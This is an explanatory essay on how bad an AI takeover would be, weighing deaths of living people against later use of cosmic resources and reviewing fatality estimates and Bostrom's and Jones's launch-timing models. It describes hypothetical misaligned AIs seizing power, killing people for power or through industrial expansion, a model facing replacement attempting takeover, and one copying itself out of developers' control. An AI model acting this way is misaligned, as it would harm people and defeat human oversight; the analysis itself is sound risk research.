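# How to Judge the Badness of an AI Takeover: Harm to Living People and the Use of Resources Afterwards

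## What an AI takeover is and two ways to judge it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth and, in time, beyond it. Most debate about it concerns how likely it is and how to prevent it. How bad it would be is a separate question with two parts. People alive at the time could die, suffer, or lose their freedom. The AI systems would also control resources afterwards, at first Earth's and later perhaps those of a great many stars, and could use them for things of little or no value. Either loss can occur without the other, so two people can agree on every fact about a takeover and still disagree about how bad it was, because one judges it by the harm to people alive at the time and the other by how the resources were used afterwards.

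The usual argument that an AI takeover could happen is that AI systems would have reasons to seek power. Money, computing hardware, weapons and influence over people all count as power, which here means roughly anything that helps an agent get what it wants, whatever that is. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that AI systems that make plans, and understand the world well enough to include people in those plans, would by default have reasons to gain and keep power. If their objectives conflicted with what people want, they would also have reasons to stop people from interfering. Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 raised the estimate to more than 10%. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, Yann LeCun has called the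 existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

### Misaligned AI and takeover

The systems in these scenarios are *misaligned*, meaning that their aims go badly against what their developers intended. Misalignment is different from incompetence. In Carlsmith's example, a system built to make money on the stock market loses money because it guessed wrong about a share price. It is not misaligned, because it was still trying to do its job, like an employee who gives a bad presentation. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company, competently working towards something the company does not want. Carlsmith admits to having no rigorous way to tell bad aims from other faults, and doubts that the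 line is always sharp.

Whether an AI is misaligned depends on what its developers intended, and developers can intend bad things. If a tyrant built an AI, it could be better for that AI to be misaligned. Calling an AI misaligned therefore doesn't settle whether it would do anything worthwhile with power if it gained it. An aligned AI also doesn't have to generally share its developers' values. For example, a house-cleaning robot can be aligned without sharing its owner's politics.

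In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisation. The AIs must be acting egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other group of humans can be controlling them. Greenblatt excludes power that the AIs get by paying for it or trading with humans, provided they largely keep their side of the deals.

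A general who stages a coup with an obedient robot army has not brought about an AI takeover, because a human is in control. Bales also sets this scenario aside. In Greenblatt's sense, AIs that buy up the world's companies from willing sellers have not taken over if they pay what they promised, but they have if they collect the power and then default. Greenblatt also excludes worlds where digital successors of humans, such as computer emulations of particular people's brains, hold an appreciable share of the power. A takeover can involve any number of AIs, just as chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though, as Carlsmith remarks, no single human or human institution rules the world.

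Other people use "takeover" more loosely, to include a world where AI systems get legal rights, work for pay and lawfully end up running most of society. Whether that would be bad at all is a separate moral question. It is clearer to use "takeover" alone for seizure by force or fraud and "peaceful takeover" for the lawful kind, though the boundary is blurry in practice. A misaligned system could get most of its power by selling useful goods and services, and could behave well for years because open defiance was not yet worth the risk.

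A transfer of power without violence can still leave people badly off afterwards. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how states could drift away from human interests without any single moment when power is seized. In its most extreme scenario, AI systems provide most of the economic value and do most of the governing, and citizens struggle to keep basic autonomy under a new kind of totalitarian system.

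### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Writers on AI risk often slide between these terms, and a good deal of confusion comes from it.

Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing human extinction if it leaves every human in the universe dead within 300 years. "Dead" has a slightly broader meaning than usual. It includes someone whose brain an AI rewired without informed consent, if the result was an extremely different person, but not someone who freely chose to become a digital mind.

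Disempowerment means that people lose their say over the future, whether or not anybody dies. Bales distinguishes three forms of it:

- *Domination*: AI systems have illegitimate power over people. "Illegitimate" matters, because a good basketball coach also has power over the players, but with their consent and for their benefit.
- *Incapacitation*: AI systems undermine people's ability to build good lives, for instance to get food and shelter or form social ties.
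- *Disenfranchisement*: humans no longer influence the direction civilisation takes. Even a human dictator's whims would count as human influence here, so a dictatorship, whatever else is wrong with it, does not disenfranchise humanity as a species.

Much of the discussion of takeover is about disenfranchisement, which is compatible with a comfortable life. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes an outcome in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence. The loss is permanent only if people have no realistic means of getting their influence back. Handing decisions to a more capable machine does not qualify if people can still challenge those decisions and change the arrangement. Much of this is also called "loss of control", and according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the people who use that phrase are divided over it.

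The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, defines an existential risk as a threat either to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to reduce its potential drastically and permanently. An existential catastrophe happens when that threat comes true. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), point out that human extinction is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for such a catastrophe. If a misaligned AI pushed humanity aside and created a future worth almost nothing, that would be an existential catastrophe even if the AI conserved some humans, as people have done with giant pandas. Conversely, AIs that killed every human could carry on the civilisation humans had started, so intelligent life from Earth would not have ended. Whether its potential had been lost would depend on what the AIs did next.

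For this reason Carlsmith treats "permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe" as a separate premise, the last of six. A person could accept the other five and still reject this one. They might think that intelligent systems tend towards good aims as they come to understand more. Carlsmith doubts this, at least if the reason is supposed to be that good aims are intrinsically right. They might also expect the AIs to be conscious by default, with pleasures and satisfied preferences of their own that make the future worth something.

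The word "potential" is also hard to define. Carlsmith borrows a definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, who deliberately leaves open how to measure potential. If it is the best future still open, a permanent dictatorship may not reduce it, since the dictator could in principle choose to do wonderful things. If it is the expected value of the future, learning that the universe is much smaller than people had thought would be an existential catastrophe. Neither result is very satisfying, but the rough idea of a permanent and drastic loss of the chance of a good future is clear enough for most cases.

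### Two criteria

One way to judge a takeover, the *harm criterion*, is by what happens to the people alive when it occurs: how many die or are injured, and how much freedom and how many years of life they lose. The other way, the *allocation criterion*, is by how much value comes from the available resources over the long run. By this criterion, a takeover is bad to the extent that the AIs produce less value with those resources than someone else would have.

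The resources are the *cosmic endowment*, all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Bostrom makes a deliberately conservative estimate of how many people it could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, a little more than Earth has now, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. If minds can run on computers, the figure is far larger. Bostrom assumes that one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that 10¹⁷ are enough to run one human mind, which gives 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in total. These inputs are guesses, and the supercluster is only a small part of what a civilisation might reach. But even if the totals were too high by a factor of a billion, Earth's present population would still be a tiny fraction of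 them.

Whether those possible people matter is an old dispute in ethics, and it largely explains why someone would favour one criterion over the other. Bostrom (2026) describes two views in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. On a *person-affecting* view, only the interests of people who exist regardless of what we choose matter. On an *impersonal* view, possible future generations matter too, including people whose existence depends on our choices. An empty galaxy may therefore be an enormous loss on the impersonal view, but it is no loss to anyone on the person-affecting view because nobody exists who misses out on it.

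Bostrom's 2003 paper explains why the person-affecting view mostly does not protect our descendants, even though we will presumably have descendants whatever happens. Any action with large effects on the future also changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg, so different people are born. Hardly any particular future person ends up better or worse off, since that person would never have lived under the other choice.

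Both criteria can matter on either view. The impersonal view also counts the deaths of living people as a loss, though the numbers above can far outweigh it. And a person-affecting view can give reasons to care about how the cosmic endowment is used. If medicine advanced so far that some people now alive lived long enough to use a share of it, an AI that wasted it would be taking something from them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the chance of people living that long was too large to ignore. What living people stand to lose depends heavily on that chance.

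### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases help us judge the deaths separately from the use of resources. In each, misaligned AIs have seized power and people will never get it back, so the loss of control is the same.

| Case | People alive at the takeover | Resources afterwards | Human extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The AIs kill half of humanity | The AIs use them as well as people would have | No | No |
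| B | Nobody dies, and everyone lives comfortably on Earth | Everything else goes to something worthless | No | Yes |
| C | The AIs kill everyone | The AIs waste them | Yes | Yes |
| D | Nobody dies | The AIs use them as well as people would have | No | No |

The "No" for A and D in the last column depends on a choice to count good things that AIs bring about towards the potential of life from Earth. Ord's definition allows this because it includes new kinds of moral agents under "humanity". A reader who thinks that only a future directed by humans could fulfil that potential would write "Yes" in all four rows.

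Both criteria rank case D best and case C worst, allowing for ties, but they disagree about A and B. B is far better by the harm criterion, because the AIs kill about four billion people in A and nobody in B. By the allocation criterion, A is far better, because the whole cosmic endowment does as much good as it would have done in human hands, while in B only one planet goes to anything of value. Adding more facts about either case will not remove this conflict.

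Even a faint concern for humans might be enough to produce something like B, because Greenblatt estimates that AIs could preserve Earth using probably less than one billionth of the resources they would eventually command. A is stranger, because its AIs are willing to kill billions of people and yet would make about as good use of a galaxy as people would. Its death toll is plausible, though, since Greenblatt roughly guesses that about half of living people would die, on average, in a takeover.

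Greenblatt adds that whether that figure is 25% or 90% probably should not change what anyone does. Even a takeover with survivors, Greenblatt notes, would leave humans disempowered and probably lead to much worse uses of the cosmic endowment. By the harm criterion, the difference between 25% and 90% is more than five billion people.

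## How many people a takeover would kill

No AI takeover has happened, so every figure for how deadly one would be is a judgement. Greenblatt calls the Redwood Research notes behind the estimate of one half "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. The notes are still worth examining in detail because Greenblatt builds the estimate from separate guesses, so a reader who disagrees with one guess can change it and see how much the estimate changes.

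The estimate of one half is an average over all the ways a takeover might go, weighted by how likely each is. The average would be the same if there were a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that no one does, or if half of all people were certain to die. The estimate assumes that a takeover happens, so it doesn't include the probability of one.

Greenblatt names three ways a takeover could kill people. AIs might kill people to seize or keep power. Their industry might expand until people cannot live on Earth. Or they might actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. Most of the argument is about industrial expansion.

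### Industrial expansion and the price of sparing people

The simplest case is an AI that neither likes nor dislikes people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that it would kill everyone. Living things contain energy that the AI could use. Soares recalled, without having rechecked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI could take energy from both the biosphere and the Sun, and if it surrounded the Sun with machines to collect the light, Earth would freeze. Greenblatt worries more about heat, since industry on a large enough scale could boil the oceans. Either way, AIs with all the power and no reason to spare anyone would kill everybody as a side effect.

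They disagree about how likely AIs are to have a strong enough reason to spare people. Sparing them would mainly delay the AIs' expansion into space, and because distant galaxies are receding, an AI that sets out later can reach fewer of them. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would then lose well under a billionth of everything they could ever use. They would give up the most by preserving Earth as it is. They would give up less by moving people into shelters while factories cover the planet, and less still by scanning people's brains and running them as software, perhaps a trillionth of the total.

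Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, made the same argument in a 2023 reply to Soares. He put the gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. For humanity, a trillionth is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would happily spend more than that on protecting nature, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. So to spare people, an AI would only need preferences messy enough that one of them happened to favour people, even if it wasn't kind in any ordinary sense. He could see putting the chance of this as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

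MacAskill repeated the argument in May 2026, in the discussion below Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (longtermists are people who give great weight to the far future). MacAskill says that present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. If there are many AIs, only a few of them need a reason to keep humans alive. Their reasons could include nostalgia, promises they made to win people's help, or wanting to experiment on humans.

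An AI could also have a motive to spare people because of what others might do for it. It might meet aliens who would give it something in return for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt also mentions *acausal trade*, which is cooperation between parties who never communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. Or an AI might suspect that it is living in a simulation whose makers will reward it for sparing people. Even a small chance of such a benefit matters, because keeping humans alive would take so few of the AI's resources.

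Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AIs have at least a weak motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a weak motive fails anyway. People would therefore survive the expansion in roughly 70% of takeovers (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). There is also perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, with a weight of more than one in a thousand, which would probably overcome most of what makes a weak one fail. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15% and raises survival to about 72%. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly, which raises survival slightly more. Greenblatt's final estimate is a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

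### When a weak motive would not be enough

An AI that cares much more about the near future than the far future might refuse to wait, because it could lose far more than a millionth of what it values by delaying a month. Greenblatt points out that this impatience also makes takeover less likely, because the AI has less to gain from rewards far in the future and more reason to accept a deal with people now.

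Competition is a bigger problem. If several AIs are racing to claim resources, one that pauses to build shelters may lose most of its share to the others, even though the delay would barely reduce the total they could claim together. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead fairly easily, and so expects less conflict.

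An AI could also never get around to keeping people alive. People and organisations are bad at attending to small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a vast industrial expansion might be better at this, and finds such neglect plausible but unlikely.

Whether an AI that "cares a little" about people would spare them also depends on what form the caring takes. A commenter below Greenblatt's notes sketches an AI that loses one point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses for itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, which is what it gains from eight million stars. Suppose that sparing everyone means giving up a billionth of the stars it can reach. If it can reach only the 10¹³ stars of the Virgo Supercluster, it gives up 10,000 stars by sparing everyone, so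 it does. If it can reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, a billionth is an entire galaxy, worth 10¹⁴ points, and the same AI kills everyone. An AI that reserves a fixed share of its resources for people would spare them in both cases if that share were at least a billionth. The argument that an AI would spare people because doing so takes a tiny fraction of its resources depends on this kind of proportional concern.

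The same commenter doubts that AIs would have even a weak motive to spare people, and puts the probability at 10–15% at most. The commenter assigns about 1% to preferences picked up in training, another 1% to acausal trade with humans in other branches of reality, and most of the rest to aliens. Greenblatt's estimate depends more on this probability than on any other number. With 12.5% instead of 85%, expansion kills a large share of people in nearly nine out of ten takeovers, rather than one in four.

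### Killing for power, killing from hostility, and the total

AIs could find it useful to kill people during the takeover. Weak concern for people wouldn't do much to prevent this, because sparing them could put the AIs' whole victory at risk, rather than just delay them by a month. Greenblatt thinks this could kill most people or almost nobody. Weaker AIs are more likely to kill, since they would find it harder to be sure of winning with billions of people around. Failed takeover attempts could be deadly too. If there are many rogue AIs, it is more likely that at least one would gain from something like a pandemic. But AIs might want human allies for a while. Greenblatt guesses that, in worlds where industrial expansion has not already killed everyone, killing during the takeover eliminates 25% of people on average and carries a 5% chance of extinction.

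The number of deaths also depends on how long an AI can wait before acting. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small survey from December 2025, notes that companies usually replace their models before long. A model facing replacement might attempt a takeover even with poor odds of success, which suggests it would use or at least threaten violence. A model that had copied itself out of its developers' control could wait until it was strong enough to win with less killing.

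Soares argues that AIs would have a reason to kill people even after winning, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks it would be easier to take people apart for materials than to watch them all. A participant in the 2023 discussion replied that even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with a human body. This seems right for an AI that already runs a solar system, but it is less reassuring about the first months, when an AI has few resources and people still have weapons.

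Killing most people is also much easier than killing all of them. An article in Scientific American starts from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. This is a good reason to keep Greenblatt's 5% well below the average death toll during a takeover, although living in a remote place would not protect anyone if the oceans boiled.

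Greenblatt considers active hostility unlikely. AIs might develop odd preferences about humans because their training data is full of humans, or they might harm people to threaten another agent that cares about those people. But Greenblatt expects that an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific than a preference about what happens to the people now alive.

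| Cause of death | Chance of very many deaths | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| Seizing or keeping power | No figure | 5% | 25% |
| Active wish to harm people | 8% | 4% | No figure |

Adding up the extinction column gives 24%, and treating the causes as independent gives about 22%. Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, Greenblatt thinks about 35% of people die on average, so the expected death toll is

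0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The notes do not derive the 35%, but it is consistent with the other guesses. Those guesses imply that, among takeovers without extinction, expansion kills about 16% of people on average, the struggle for power about 21%, and hostility perhaps 3%. If these three risks are independent, they kill about 36% of people in total.

### Whether weak concern would keep existing people alive

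Soares's main reply to the argument that sparing humans would take few of an AI's resources is that an AI with a weak preference about humans would probably not satisfy it with the humans who already exist. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Because preferences interact, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to change them. Similarly, many people want to preserve nature, but if they could, they would probably remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the larvae that eat other animals alive.

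Suppose an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, so humanity would end as soon as one person wished for that. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples, which are not predictions, to show that people would like few of the many ways an AI could care slightly about them. In the 2023 post, Soares says making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

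I would put this differently for two kinds of AI.

 

The reply is strong if the AI wants the world to contain a certain kind of thing, because existing people are unlikely to be the best possible version of it. It is weaker if the AI follows a rule of leaving others alone. A commenter in the 2023 discussion suggests that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such a rule would give them no reason to create humans, and it would protect a planet of octopus people just as well, but it would also give them no reason to replace existing people with something better. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behaviour in training is little evidence of what an AI will do once it has far more options, and no system that powerful exists to test.

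The dispute is partly about what counts as death. Soares does not count people as surviving if an AI replaces them with an improved copy of humanity. Greenblatt's definition of death likewise includes people whose brains an AI has rewired. If the distortion argument is right, the 8% for harmful wishes should therefore be higher and the 85% for weak concern lower.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

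John Clark Levin, writing on the forum LessWrong in 2026, expects about 89% of people to die if AIs take over. That figure comes from a wider forecast about superintelligence. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves only a tiny fraction of humanity alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

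The 89% figure assumes that none of the 63% counts as takeover. If half of people die on average in the middle range, the expected toll is (29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 0.89, which leaves out any takeover that kills almost nobody. If, for example, ten of those 63 percentage points were bloodless takeovers, the expected toll would be 33/47, or about 70%. So some of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt comes from what each counts as a takeover, not from different views about how AIs would behave.

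Levin also has reasons to expect either few deaths or nearly total death:

- People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight. They would either beat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them.
- Defences tend to hold until they collapse. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they run out of room, and an army can protect civilians until it loses.
- Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few crashes have just the right force to kill half the passengers.
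- When today's AI systems defy people, they are often confused or malicious rather than calculating. A rogue AI might not stop to compare the price of sparing people with the value of distant galaxies.

The airliner comparison is the least convincing, because passengers all go through much the same crash, while people live all over the planet and an AI can choose when to stop killing. The point about resistance is better, but it assumes that people notice in time and still have the means to fight. An AI that first gained control of weapons, factories and communications would have little to fear from people. Levin thinks this would require almost instant and total disempowerment, and an AI that cares just enough to avoid killing people on purpose but too little to avoid killing them by accident.

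Linch, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, also finds a death rate of around 35% implausible, and thinks that rates under 5% and over 95% are both likelier, even in very violent takeovers. This can be compatible with Greenblatt's 35%, which is an average. The average would be roughly the same if nearly everyone died in a third of takeovers and hardly anyone died in the rest. But the distribution of death tolls affects the risk of extinction. If middling tolls almost never happen, an expected toll of 50% means about a 50% chance that nearly everyone dies, which is twice Greenblatt's figure for extinction.

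### Survival in poor conditions

The human species could survive a takeover that kills almost everyone. *Quick polls on AGI doom* lists outcomes in which an AI keeps about a thousand people in a space station forever, or shelters a thousand in a bunker until they can repopulate Earth. A thousand survivors would be one person in eight million. MacAskill thinks the species is more than 50% likely, and maybe 80% or more, to survive past 2100 if AI disempowers humanity, but a takeover could still kill billions. The estimate also includes cases where most people are fairly content with losing power, so it covers more than takeover by force.

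One respondent to the poll objected that these halfway outcomes are unstable, because people who are powerless, useless and in the way end up dead. The poll's author replied that humans tolerate many species that are slightly in their way, but admitted that humans wiped out some close competitors. We can't infer much about AIs from either pattern, because AIs might not need people for anything or might have unusual reasons to keep them.

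Uploading people as software makes the count harder. Greenblatt counts uploaded people as alive if they chose it or would accept it after thinking it over, and as dead otherwise. People who accept the copying but hate what happens to the copy also count as dead. Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose an AI makes Earth uninhabitable and then offers everyone a choice between a cramped shelter and a pleasant digital life. Most people might choose the digital life, but their consent would mean little because the AI ruined the alternative. And if the AI stores the scans and never runs them, it is hard to see how anyone has survived.

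Some outcomes could be worse than death. Greenblatt's main example is an AI that harms people to threaten someone else who cares about them, since a threat works better if the harm is terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that satisfies all of people's apparent wishes, including spiteful and vengeful ones, and so fills a small world with cruelty. A death count doesn't measure this suffering or the years of life the victims would lose.

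### Estimates from 2026

Greenblatt's estimates have changed over time, which shows how uncertain they are. In the 2023 discussion of Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. A later edit lowered the chance of killing more than 99% to about 20%, and put the chance of killing more than half at 40%. The 2025 notes put extinction alone at 25%.

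Most estimates from 2026 are of something slightly different from how many people a takeover would kill. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the "point of no return", when people no longer have a plausible way to stop them, will want to eliminate humanity. If those AIs do not eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, which adds 24 percentage points. That added risk includes nuclear war and AIs that faithfully serve an abhorrent regime, so we can't use it to work out how deadly an AI takeover would be.

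Christiano wrote in September 2026 that "most people could die" if people permanently lose control of superintelligence, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Christiano gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Greenblatt's 25% is the chance of extinction if a takeover happens, whereas Hubinger's figure is the overall chance. If both figures were right and takeover were the only route to extinction, the chance of a takeover would have to be over 40%. It would have to be even higher for extinction to happen within Hubinger's ten years, because Greenblatt's 25% includes extinctions that take up to 300 years after the takeover.

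## What living people would lose, and compared with what

A takeover that killed half of humanity would end about four billion lives. Those people would all have died eventually, so the size of their loss depends on how much longer they would otherwise have lived.

The harm criterion can measure this loss in at least three units. Counting lives gives the same weight to the death of an eight-year-old and an eighty-year-old, while counting life-years gives more weight to the child's death because the child had more years left. Health economists often use *quality-adjusted life-years* (QALYs), which weight each year by how good it is, so a year of serious illness might count as half a year of good health. Unlike the other two units, QALYs can reflect harm to survivors. If AIs killed nobody but made every remaining year half as good, the loss in QALYs would be the same as if they had halved everyone's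 remaining life.

Life-years and QALYs both need a baseline. If the four billion victims would otherwise have lived 40 more years on average, they lose 160 billion life-years in total. If well-behaved AI would instead have kept them alive for 1,400 years each, they lose 5.6 trillion, 35 times as much for the same killings. Both baselines come from Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

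About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. At that rate, four billion people die in about 65 years. Bostrom therefore thinks building superintelligence should be compared to risky surgery for a heart condition that will kill the patient without treatment, not to Russian roulette, where a player who puts the gun down is safe.

The 1,400-year baseline makes a takeover much worse, because each victim loses far more. But it also makes the risk of a takeover more worth taking, because nobody gets the 1,400 years unless somebody builds the AI.

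### Launch now or never

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view for the length of the paper and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and simulations. In the simplest model there are two options, to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Four other symbols describe people's lives:

- *m₀* is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence.
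- *m₁* is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch.
- *q₀* is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
- *q₁* is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

If the yearly chance of dying stays at *m*, a person can expect to live another 1/*m* years. Never launching therefore gives the average person *q₀*/*m₀* QALYs. Launching gives *q₁*/*m₁* with probability 1 − *x*, and nothing otherwise. Launching comes out ahead if

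(1 − *x*) · *q₁*/*m₁* > *q₀*/*m₀*,

which rearranges to

*x* < 1 − (*q₀* · *m₁*)/(*q₁* · *m₀*).

The 40 years without AI are roughly the global life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age of the world's population, a little over 30. This makes *m₀* 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, roughly 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If a year is equally good with and without AI, the cut-off is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At exactly 97% risk, the average person could expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years from launching, compared with 40 from never launching.

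If AI added only 20 years, for example because it failed to cure ageing, remaining life expectancy would be 60 years and the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, the cut-off would rise to 67%.

The 97% figure therefore depends mostly on a guess about medicine. Bostrom considers the estimate of 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence could also prevent many accidents and infections. But even a one-third chance of killing everybody is very high, and it follows from a smaller gain in life expectancy than many countries achieved in the twentieth century.

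### Discounting, risk aversion and waiting

Most of the 1,400 years are a long way off, and many people care less about the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, typically 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years now and 40 expected years are worth about 18, so the cut-off falls from 97% to 44%.

People also dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom allows for this by making the value of a life proportional to its QALYs raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling a person's QALYs then makes their life only about 1.67 times as valuable.

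Developers could also launch AI later, rather than now or never, and researchers could use the delay to make it safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. The table gives the best delay under each assumption, based on Bostrom's results. The cut-offs in the lower three rows follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best delay if risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year |
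|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, and life after AI twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 61% | 8.4 years |

The assumptions matter a great deal to whether launching beats never launching, and less to how long to wait. Waiting works by the same logic in every row. Each year of delay lowers the risk, but some people die during it who would otherwise have reached the long life. In the simplest version, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

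(*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*),

where *r* is the rate at which the risk shrinks, here about 0.105. This gives about 19%. At that point another year would remove two percentage points of risk, while ordinary deaths would cost about as much. If safety work halved the risk every year, the launch would come at about 3%. Very slow progress also favours launching early, because waiting then buys so little.

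The formula probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, whereas most real people face a low chance for decades and then a high one. This doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on life expectancy, but it greatly affects how long it is best to wait. If the rate is 0.8% instead of 2.5%, the best level of risk at which to launch falls from 19% to about 6%, and the best delay grows from 9.4 years to nearly 20. The true best delay would be a little shorter, because the people now alive would become more likely to die as they aged during the wait.

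In his more elaborate models, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can test the system itself and get its help. This favours building the system quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. Progress against ageing by other means would justify a longer wait. If it became clear that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years with no more risk of dying than they now face in ten.

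### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones had already worked through a similar trade-off, in which the main benefit was higher living standards. In the first of his two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones says these risk figures are invented. The problem is how many years to use the AI.

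The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. In the United States the ratio is about 6, since a typical value for a year of life is $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. The best time to stop is when the ratio reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

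How soon the ratio reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under *logarithmic utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about 1 in 3. Economists describe how quickly the value falls with a parameter, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher when the value falls faster. If γ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping point is a ratio of 5. Americans have already passed that ratio, so in this case it is best not to use the AI at all.

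In Jones's other model, AI poses a single, immediate risk of extinction but can also help people live longer. If γ is 2 and AI only speeds up growth, the highest risk worth taking is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise this only to 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the cut-off rises to 29%. With γ at 3, halving the death rate raises it from 1.9% to 26.5%. Longer lives make so much difference because extra consumption adds little to a life that is already comfortable, whereas extra years are what extinction would take away.

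This explains most of the difference between Jones's cautious results and Bostrom's bold ones. Bostrom's gain is mainly extra years. His risk aversion also applies to QALYs, with a parameter of only 0.26, so it discourages risk-taking much less than Jones's γ of 2 or 3, which applies to consumption.

Jones's model adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each time, including people born later, so it is not strictly person-affecting. Giving the future more weight favours caution if AI brings only wealth. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers the cut-off from 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

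Jones leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Tom Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, he found that some pause was best in certain cases.

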